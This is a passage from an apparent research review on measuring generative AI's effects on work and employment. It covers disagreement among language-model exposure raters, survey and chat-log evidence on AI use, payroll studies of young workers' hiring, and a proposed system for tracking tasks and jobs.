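Most recent indices use a language model as the rater, so the choice of model also affects the result. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models from three companies rate the 1,100 combinations of activity and occupation in their British index, using the same rubric. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending only on the model. Their earlier figure for this share was 13 per cent.

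The models agreed much better on the order of jobs, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs. Running the same model again barely changed the order, but switching to another version from the same company changed it as much as switching companies did. Henseke and colleagues therefore use a job's rank instead of its score and average over all nine models. Averaging raises the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96, but it cannot remove an error that all nine models share.

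*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) also found that eight models agreed only moderately on the level of exposure. The correlation between scores was 0.68 for two current models from different providers, 0.54 for an older and a newer version of Meta's Llama, and 0.36 for two versions of Amazon's Nova. The disagreements came from different but defensible readings of the rubric, so a better model would not necessarily resolve them.

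Newer models sometimes agree. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had three recent models score nearly 18,000 tasks for how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. The average occupation scored 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100 across the three models, and the occupation scores of two of them had a correlation of 0.97. Their scores had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the 2023 benchmark, but this fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the researchers left out physical tasks. Much of the agreement with the benchmark therefore comes from recognising which work is physical. Some of the remaining disagreement is expected because the two measures define exposure differently.

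Consistent labels can also be inaccurate. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. More than 20 per cent of the labels changed when the model had no evidence, compared with fewer than 1.6 per cent when it was given retrieved passages. Models given the same five articles will tend to give the same answer, even if the articles are a poor guide to the task.

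The choice of model can even reverse a finding. Henseke and colleagues compared online job adverts in more and less exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT, allowing for how easily people can do the work from home. Adverts rose in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones under the ratings of seven of the nine models, but fell slightly under those of the other two.

### A national survey of workers

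A survey can ask people whether they use AI on any platform, and it can include those who don't. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four rounds of a national online survey between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 American adults. Workers typed in their job title and saw the ten O*NET activities rated most important for that occupation. They ticked the ones they do, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI.

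By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job. The survey is a more independent test of the benchmark than Claude's logs, and the result depends heavily on the integration credit.

| Benchmark version | Variation in use explained, across occupations | Across activities |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for added software | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Half credit | 40% | 34% |
| Full credit | 50% | 44% |

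One plausible reason is that ordinary chatbots now do much of what needed added software in 2023, such as reading long documents and working with images. The table is a good reason to prefer full credit for predicting who uses AI today. It does not show that 74.1 million workers could do half their work in half the time, because people use AI for many tasks where it saves less than half the time.

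The exposure scores err in a consistent direction for clerical work. Bick and colleagues used the full-credit version of the scores to predict the share of workers in each occupation who use AI.

| Occupation | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
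| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Information security analysts | 57% | 85% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers handle confidential data, follow fixed procedures and have little incentive to experiment, while people in jobs where AI use was higher than predicted have more freedom to decide how they work. This is plausible, though they did not test it. Some of the most surprising figures may be noise, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. With 20 respondents, a reported share of 61 per cent has a margin of error of about 21 points.

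### Why chat records favour generic activities

The survey and the chat records differ widely on what people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with data from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot over the same 332 activities. The table shows the largest activity in each source.

| Activity | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
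| Edit written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Find information in print or online | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Direct organisational operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Far more than 2.4 per cent of workers edit documents. But O*NET usually describes work by its purpose, so for most occupations editing is part of a larger activity such as preparing reports. A classifier that reads a chat usually does not know the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with a dataset, the matching O*NET activity is "Research topics in area of expertise", but the classifier is likely to choose an activity about analysing data to find trends, which is not on the list for economics professors.

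When researchers convert activities into occupation scores, the professor's chat wrongly raises the scores of occupations that do list data analysis. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation scores built from chat records, including Anthropic's, are likely to be inaccurate.

Even perfect classification would not turn chat counts into adoption rates. The number of chats about a task is

chats = share of work × adoption × chats each time

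Suppose writing reports makes up 10 per cent of all work, half the people who write them use AI, and each report takes one chat. Suppose also that fixing code makes up 5 per cent of all work, a fifth of the people who do it use AI, and each fix takes ten chats. Fixing code then produces twice as many chats as writing reports (0.05 × 0.2 × 10 against 0.10 × 0.5 × 1), although its adoption rate is less than half as high.

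The survey can also misrecord how people use AI, because workers could tick only activities on O*NET's list for their occupation. Someone who used AI only to edit text had to record it as something else or not at all. In an earlier round that asked about basic activities, writing was the most common use, as it is in ChatGPT's records. Some of the disagreement also comes from the platforms' data. The three companies count chats differently and have different users, and the correlations between their figures are only 0.08 to 0.38.

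### Why most people who do a task don't use AI for it

Bick and colleagues describe AI use as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. But fewer than 3 per cent of detailed activities have an adoption rate above 50 per cent. Reading documents for technical information has the highest rate, at 61 per cent.

An exposure score is the same for everyone who does a task, so it can't explain why two people with the same work differ in their use of AI. In the survey, the activity explains 11 per cent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13 per cent. Adding the worker's identity raises it to 44 per cent, because some people use AI for most of what they do and others for none.

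Bick and colleagues think that learning is part of the reason. Once people have worked out how to use AI for one thing, trying it on another takes less effort. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- Users with at least six months' experience use AI for 0.4 more activities than newer users in similar jobs.
- A worker who uses AI for 10 per cent more of their other activities is 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to use it for any given one.
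- People whose work lends itself to AI are also more likely to use it at home.

Enthusiastic users probably start earlier, so the first result is weak evidence on its own. For the other two, the researchers predicted each worker's use from how often other people use AI for the same activities, which removes the effect of the worker's own enthusiasm. This works only if enthusiastic people do not choose jobs with more AI-friendly activities. The researchers could control for broad occupational groups, but controlling for detailed occupations left too little variation for a reliable estimate. Employers' rules may also matter, but the survey did not cover them.

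If the main obstacle is learning to use AI, adoption will keep rising even without better models, so today's figures will understate use in a few years. If the obstacles are confidentiality and compliance, adoption will rise only when employers change their rules or the software.

Adoption rates from the survey also need care in a forecast, because they measure the share of people who use AI regularly, while calculating hours saved requires the share of work for which people use it. For preparing research reports, 61 per cent of people use AI regularly. If they used it for two reports in five, AI would be involved in only 24 per cent of the reports. The gap can be large in practice. Many doctors with an AI scribe, for example, used it in fewer than half of their visits.

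### What the logs leave out and what they add

A chat log contains only the work that people bring to the chatbot, so it omits the hours they spend on the same task without AI and the work of colleagues who never use it. A thousand requests to draft contracts could be most of the contracts in a small country or a tiny fraction of those in a large one. To calculate the share of contract work done with AI, a researcher needs the total from another source, such as law firms' billing records.

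Each company also has records only of its own product. A doctor's AI scribe and a lawyer's research service may never appear in Claude's consumer chats, even if a similar model runs inside them. Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude to authorise drug refills, a task with the highest possible benchmark score, but a specialised medical product could be doing that work without appearing in Anthropic's records. The ChatGPT and Claude data in these comparisons also left out employer accounts, although both companies have since published figures on business use.

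For a forecast of job losses, the most serious omission from records of AI use is what happened to the person who used to do the work. A request to translate a brochure could come from a translator who now works faster, from a firm that has dismissed its translator, or from a shop owner who would never have paid for a translation. The chat would look the same in each case. Anthropic's "automated" label does not distinguish these cases, because it describes only how the user and Claude divided the work.

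Even so, records of AI use have advantages over both exposure scores and surveys. They show what people did rather than what a rater imagined or a respondent remembered. This matters because doctors and programmers have both proved poor judges of how much AI helps them. The records cover thousands of tasks, including ones too rare for a survey of 5,000 people to capture. They can also reveal change within months. In Microsoft's data, the number of goals that made up three-quarters of use rose from 20 to 28 over nine months of 2024.

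Logs can also capture automation that involves no worker. A survey of employees will miss a chatbot that answers customers by itself, but the chatbot sends its requests to the model through an API, which can be logged. Only 30 per cent of customer service representatives in the survey said they use AI, yet the occupation ranks second in Anthropic's measure, and its main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. Researchers need employers' records to find out whether that software has replaced any representatives.

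## Employment records and the data needed to detect displacement

Employers' payroll and hiring records can show whether people still have jobs, which chat logs and exposure scores can't. Economists use these records to test the scores. They group occupations by exposure and compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI is displacing workers, employment should grow more slowly in the more exposed occupations. The test needs no data on working time, but any error in the scores carries over into the result.

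### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known test of this kind is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by GPT-4's ratings from the 2023 benchmark, divided them into five groups and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

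Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. There is no sign of widespread job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations, where their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the top two groups while growing by about 10 per cent in the other three. The study's headline figure comes from these two numbers:

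shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 19 per cent

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in the exposed occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen by only two. The 19 per cent figure therefore does not mean that AI has removed 19 per cent of young people's jobs.

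The measure also counts people twice if they take less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones. Suppose three of the 57 do this and nothing else changes. Exposed employment falls from 57 to 54, other employment rises from 43 to 46, and the shortfall is 11 per cent although everyone still has a job. Such moves may explain some of the real gap but probably not all of it, because young people's total employment fell slightly while that of every older age group grew.

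In November 2025, an earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a headline relative decline of 16 per cent, based on data up to September. That estimate came from a model that controls for anything affecting a whole firm in a given month, so a firm's general difficulties are not counted as an effect of AI. It is not comparable with the newer figure of 19 per cent, which comes from a simpler measure. On that measure, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026.

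The within-firm estimate has also become less certain. After the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations, the estimate still had the same direction but depended more on the details of the model.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Rates of leaving fell among young workers everywhere, and at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Reduced hiring counts as displacement if AI caused it.

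The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from records of how people use Claude. Young people's employment has done worse in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, with no clear effect at older ages. There is no such pattern for use in which people work alongside Claude. It is not obvious why a purely economic slowdown would follow that distinction, though chat records are an imperfect guide to what happens in an occupation.

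### Rival explanations

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. They employ more graduates, and more of their work can be done from home. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, controlling for several of these differences and using firms with records since January 2018. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group minus the change in the least exposed group.

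| Control | Difference (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the results. Rates were an obvious alternative explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office work.

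Remote work is a more disputed explanation. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports on research that found working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, which may explain the difference.

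Education matters most, since controlling for it halves the gap. Among occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, the more exposed ones did little worse than the rest, which could mean that the graduate job market was weak in general. But exposed occupations with few graduates also lost young workers, which a weak graduate market would not explain. The data cannot fully separate the effects of education and AI exposure, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates. AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect.

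Some of the decline also reverses a pandemic boom. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. By November 2022 they had lost the first 13 points and were back to their old position. They lost the other 17 afterwards, when the return to normal should already have been complete. However, a 2026 paper by Frank, Sabet and others, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

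ADP's clients may not represent other employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The survey's figure has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so it is consistent with no gap. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference.

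The evidence for a gap is therefore good for white-collar industries but weak for the economy as a whole. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, describes the results as patterns rather than estimates of AI's effect.

### Results from France and Canada

France has a similar pattern in hiring. In October 2026 the country's central bank published a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, *Generative AI*, based on administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs. A language model scored each occupation's exposure from a French database of jobs and skills, taking account of expertise, physical presence and human contact. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the changes for workers aged 21 to 29 between November 2022 and March 2026:

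| | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The fall in hiring amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year in the most exposed occupations. But departures also fell, which left fewer posts to fill. Suppose an employer used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100. After the changes in the most exposed occupations, it hires 72 and loses 77, so it shrinks by five workers a year. It would have shrunk by 28 if departures had stayed at 100. With the changes in the least exposed occupations, it shrinks by one or two. Most of the fall in hiring is therefore what we would expect if people stayed in their jobs longer, although a graduate looking for a first job is worse off either way.

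The French researchers also linked the hiring records to a central bank survey of firms' AI use, which the American team could not do because ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous. Firms that reported intensive use did not differ significantly from others in total employment. This is useful evidence against large job losses so far, but growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and their growth could hide a reduction in employment that AI caused.

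Statistics Canada was more sceptical in November 2026, judging by the title of MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. According to a Head Topics report on the same study, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That points to a general cause but doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI. Hiring also fell in the least exposed French occupations, but by much less.

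Other studies are similarly divided. SIEPR, a policy institute at Stanford, notes that several researchers have found that employers in the United States and Britain have hired fewer young workers for jobs exposed to AI since 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three American studies that found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs. Both results can be true because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the payroll sample, so changes in their employment have little effect on the total.

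Employers' explanations for redundancies are not enough to show that AI caused them. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but adds that firms sometimes cite AI to cover other reasons. It concludes that existing studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

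### How errors in exposure scores distort these tests

All these comparisons depend on sorting occupations correctly. If the errors in an exposure score are random, they make the measured effect of exposure too small:

measured effect = true effect × (variance of true exposure / variance of measured exposure)

Random errors add to the variance of measured exposure, so the ratio is below 1. For example, suppose employment falls by 10 per cent in exposed occupations and grows by 10 per cent in the others, a true gap of 20 points. If a fifth of the workers in each group belong in the other, the measured changes are −6 and +6 per cent, and the measured gap is 12 points.

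A second score can give a rough idea of the ratio. The 2023 benchmark and Microsoft's score correlate at 0.73 across occupations. If both measured the same thing equally well and their errors were independent, the ratio would also be 0.73, and a true gap of 20 points would appear as 14.6. The two scores are not fully independent, so the ratio may be lower.

The true effect of AI is not necessarily larger than the studies found, because the formula holds only if the errors are unrelated to other influences on employment. Errors that affect a whole type of work are usually related to those influences.

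Clerical work is the clearest example. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports that accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top the French ranking. In the United States, the benchmark gives relatively high scores to receptionists, bookkeeping clerks and office clerks. Yet only 8 per cent of American receptionists say they use AI regularly. The receptionist score may be wrong, but low use doesn't prove it, because software may answer calls without a receptionist using it.

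An invented economy has 100 analysts, 100 clerks and 800 other workers. AI removes 10 of the analysts' jobs and affects no one else, so its true effect on analyst employment is −10 per cent. The number of clerks may also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as older office software or a growing public sector. The table shows the gap a researcher would find between exposed and unexposed workers, in percentage points.

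| Clerical jobs, for other reasons | Clerks correctly rated as unexposed | Clerks wrongly rated as exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | −10 | −5 |
| Fall by 20% | −8 | −15 |
| Grow by 20% | −12 | +5 |

Putting clerks in the wrong group can lead the study to understate the true effect by half, overstate it by half, or find that AI creates jobs. Overstatement is the most likely of these errors in practice, because routine office employment was already growing much more slowly than other employment before generative AI.

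The age comparison in the payroll study helps distinguish AI displacement from a long decline in clerical work. Such a decline should affect older clerks as well as young ones, and older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. But the comparison can't rule out a long decline, because employers often shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave, which mostly affects young applicants.

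If exposure scores are too high by the same amount for every occupation, the ranking and the five groups stay the same. Disagreements between language models about the level of exposure therefore matter less for this grouping than for counting highly exposed workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures. With each one, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group of occupations fell by 10 to 13 per cent. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of one measure, but all the measures could overstate the exposure of the same occupations.

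None of the five measures weights tasks by recorded working time. Anthropic's *Labor Market Impacts of AI* came closer by comparing employment data with a score that uses estimated time shares, but that score also depends on how much people use Claude, so it cannot isolate the effect of the weights. A cleaner test would keep the benchmark's task ratings, replace only the weights and re-rank the occupations. Actuaries would move up and some customer service jobs would move down. If the gap for young workers then grew, the case that AI is responsible would be stronger. Researchers without access to ADP's records could attempt a rough version using the monthly occupation-level results the Stanford team publishes.

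### What official statistics offer

Government agencies have begun to collect information on AI and work, but most of it concerns exposure to AI or use of it. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* alongside its employment projections. These could give researchers a common way to group occupations, but they do not measure how many hours a task takes or whether anyone has lost a job.

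Surveys of workers can connect AI use to employment more directly. Statistics Canada added questions on generative AI to its Labour Force Survey in March 2026, and 35.9 per cent of workers said they had used the technology for their job in the previous 12 months. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports that the share ranged from 16.3 per cent in accommodation and food services to 65.6 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services. If the agency asked these questions regularly, researchers could check whether employment changes first where use is highest.

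Business surveys record what employers do and expect. The Banque de France asked about 7,000 firms about generative AI in early 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 per cent of firms with 20 or more employees used it, ranging from 64 per cent of the smallest firms to 83 per cent of those with at least 1,000 staff. Only 31 per cent of the firms using it, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. Counting adopters would therefore greatly overstate how many firms have gains they could turn into job cuts.

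Firms' answers about AI and jobs depend on the question asked. The French firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In a separate survey of euro-area firms, the Banque de France (2026) found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services expected faster employment growth. Both findings can be true, because a firm that is winning customers may invest in AI and hire more people while expecting to need fewer than it would have without AI.

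None of these surveys measures how people divide their working time among tasks, and the American Time Use Survey is too coarse to provide this data.

O*NET may soon publish its own AI scores. In June 2026, Putka, Voss and Lewis proposed 16 indices in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, a report for the National Center for O*NET Development, which runs the database. The indices would cover the factors that determine performance, how well people perform tasks, how they contribute to the workplace in other ways, and overall job performance. Putka and colleagues want to rely as little as possible on outside data that a company might stop publishing. That would make the indices easier to maintain, though it may leave little room for chatbot records.

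Better exposure scores from O*NET would be valuable, since 16 of the 19 main studies in the review used its data. But an index of AI's effect on performance would still not show what share of their time workers spend on each task. O*NET could collect this information at little extra cost by adding a question to its existing questionnaire about how long each task usually takes. Workers would misremember some of these times, but researchers could use their answers instead of a language model's guesses.

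The other main project, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's AI Economic Indicators, updates the payroll results every month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every worker in the country at frequent intervals and include age and occupation. Such records would show much more reliably whether young people are faring worse in jobs exposed to AI. Explaining why would also require information on what those jobs involve.

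### A system for tracking tasks and jobs

A system that could detect displacement would have to measure tasks, AI use and employment in the same workplaces. It could work as follows:

1. A statistical agency chooses a few occupations for which forecasts disagree, such as bookkeepers, pediatricians and actuaries.
2. Observers spend a short time with each occupation to draw up a list of activities. The list includes checking AI output, waiting for it and doing two things at once.
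3. The agency recruits employers, including some that have not adopted AI, and a random sample of their staff.
4. Twice a year, an app prompts each worker at random moments during working hours. The worker selects the current activity and says whether AI is involved.
5. Employers supply monthly figures for hours, staff numbers, hires, departures, output and work sent to contractors.
6. The agency links the two sets of records and repeats the exercise with the same activity list, adding new activities without changing the old ones.

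The prompts must continue after adoption because AI changes the mix of work. Researchers also need to record total hours, because drafting can take up a smaller share of the week without AI having saved any drafting time. If drafting takes 30 per cent of a 40-hour week and later 27 per cent of a 44.4-hour week, it takes 12 hours in both cases. Researchers need to measure output too, because if AI speeds up every task equally, the time shares don't change.

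The sample has to be large enough to find small changes. Suppose that AI reduces a task's time share from 30 to 27 per cent, a fall of one-tenth, similar to the effect of AI scribes on documentation in the largest comparison. For two independent waves, the number of observations needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73] / (0.30 − 0.27)² ≈ 3,500

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if it is real. Detecting a fall to 24 per cent would require only about 860 observations per wave, because the required number depends on the square of the difference.

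Repeated prompts to the same person add less information than prompts to different people, as they do in work sampling of nurses. With a correlation of 0.05 between a worker's answers, the requirements are:

| Prompts per worker in each wave | Observations needed | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,546 | 3,546 |
| 10 | 5,142 | 514 |
| 20 | 6,915 | 346 |
| 50 | 12,234 | 245 |

Twenty prompts per worker is a reasonable compromise. Following the same people across waves would reduce the required sample further, because lasting differences between them cancel out. But colleagues tend to adopt AI together, so the sample must include many employers. Comparing the change at firms with AI to the change at firms without it also takes about twice as many observations in each group and wave.

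### Telling displacement from weak demand

Payroll records and time shares can each mislead when used alone. A hypothetical office handles 1,000 cases a month in 10,000 hours, including three hours of drafting per case. The table shows four things that might happen next.

| Situation | Cases | Total hours | Drafting hours per case | Drafting share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 30% |
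| Displacement | 1,000 | 9,000 | 2 | 22% |
| Reallocation of time | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 20% |
| Weak demand | 900 | 9,000 | 3 | 30% |
| AI with higher demand | 1,111 | 10,000 | 2 | 22% |

Payroll data alone can't be used to distinguish displacement from weak demand, because total hours fall to 9,000 in both. Time shares aren't enough either, because they look the same under displacement as in the last row, where clients buy more of the service and nobody loses work. Displacement combines less time on the task for each case with steady or rising output and falling hours or hiring. When staff reallocate their time, they spend the saved hours on other tasks, so total hours stay the same. When demand is weak, output falls but the work on each case does not change.

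The same combination could appear if the office sent its drafting to a contractor or lowered its standards. The system therefore records contractors, and it also needs comparison firms that have not adopted AI. If drafting time falls equally at firms with and without AI, AI is probably not the cause. A fall that begins before a firm introduces AI must have another explanation or reflect the firm's plans to adopt it.

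Comparing firms with and without AI can make AI appear to create jobs even as total employment falls. A firm with AI may take customers from competitors and hire more people while the competitors shrink. Researchers would therefore have to check the results against employment in the whole occupation.

Insee (2026), France's statistics agency, finds that employment in activities exposed to AI, such as computer programming, has started to fall over the past two years in France and the United States, while value added, a measure of output, is rising. The fall seems to affect mainly young people entering the sector. Weak demand would normally reduce output too, so falling employment alongside rising output is better evidence of AI substitution than falling employment alone. But the figures could look the same if firms had hired too many programmers or moved work abroad. Records of how long programmers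 now spend on each piece of work would help distinguish these explanations.

### Cost, privacy and surveillance

The most practical objection is cost. At 346 workers per occupation, covering every occupation in O*NET would require more than 300,000 workers in each wave. It would also place demands on employers, many of whom have no simple measure of output. An agency could start with five occupations and about 1,700 workers. If each prompt takes half a minute, a wave would take ten minutes of each worker's time. Most of the money would go to recruiting employers and linking their records. A small system would provide no direct evidence about other occupations, but it could show how inaccurate the usual exposure scores are for the occupations it covers, which may be enough to decide whether to expand it.

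The French study shows that researchers can combine hiring records with answers about AI, but linking records makes privacy harder to protect. A table of hours, age, employer and occupation could identify the only cardiologist at a rural clinic even without a name. To reduce this risk, the agency can keep the linked data on its own computers and publish results only for large groups, although small occupations would then disappear from the published results. Anonymous firm identifiers like ADP's would also help protect privacy, but they would prevent the most useful comparisons. Records of AI use may also contain confidential text about patients or clients. The agency can avoid collecting this text by recording only the type of activity and the number of AI requests.

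Workers may also fear that their employer will use the system to watch them. Saying that participation is voluntary will not reassure them much if their manager is the one asking. The agency should therefore recruit workers and run the app itself, and keep the answers and the list of participants from employers. Asking about twenty random moments reveals much less about a person than a continuous software log does. A legal ban on using the answers in decisions about pay or dismissal would add protection, though employers could still monitor workers with the logs they already hold.

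People also change what they record once someone uses it to judge them. Lawyers already describe their hours in ways that clients will accept, and once the software company told its developers to double their pull requests, the number of requests was no longer a neutral measure of output. If bookkeepers believe that recording data entry will put their jobs at risk, they may report that time as advising clients. Keeping the data from managers reduces this incentive but cannot remove it, because workers may still fear that the published results will encourage job cuts across their occupation.

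A constant bias would have little effect on comparisons between waves. If workers always report spending 27 per cent of their time on a task that takes 30 per cent, the measured change is still roughly right. A bias that grows as people become more worried about AI is more serious, because it would look exactly like AI saving time on the task. Observers should therefore follow a small random group of volunteers in every wave and compare their observations with the workers' answers. If the difference widens from one wave to the next, part of the apparent saving comes from a change in reporting.
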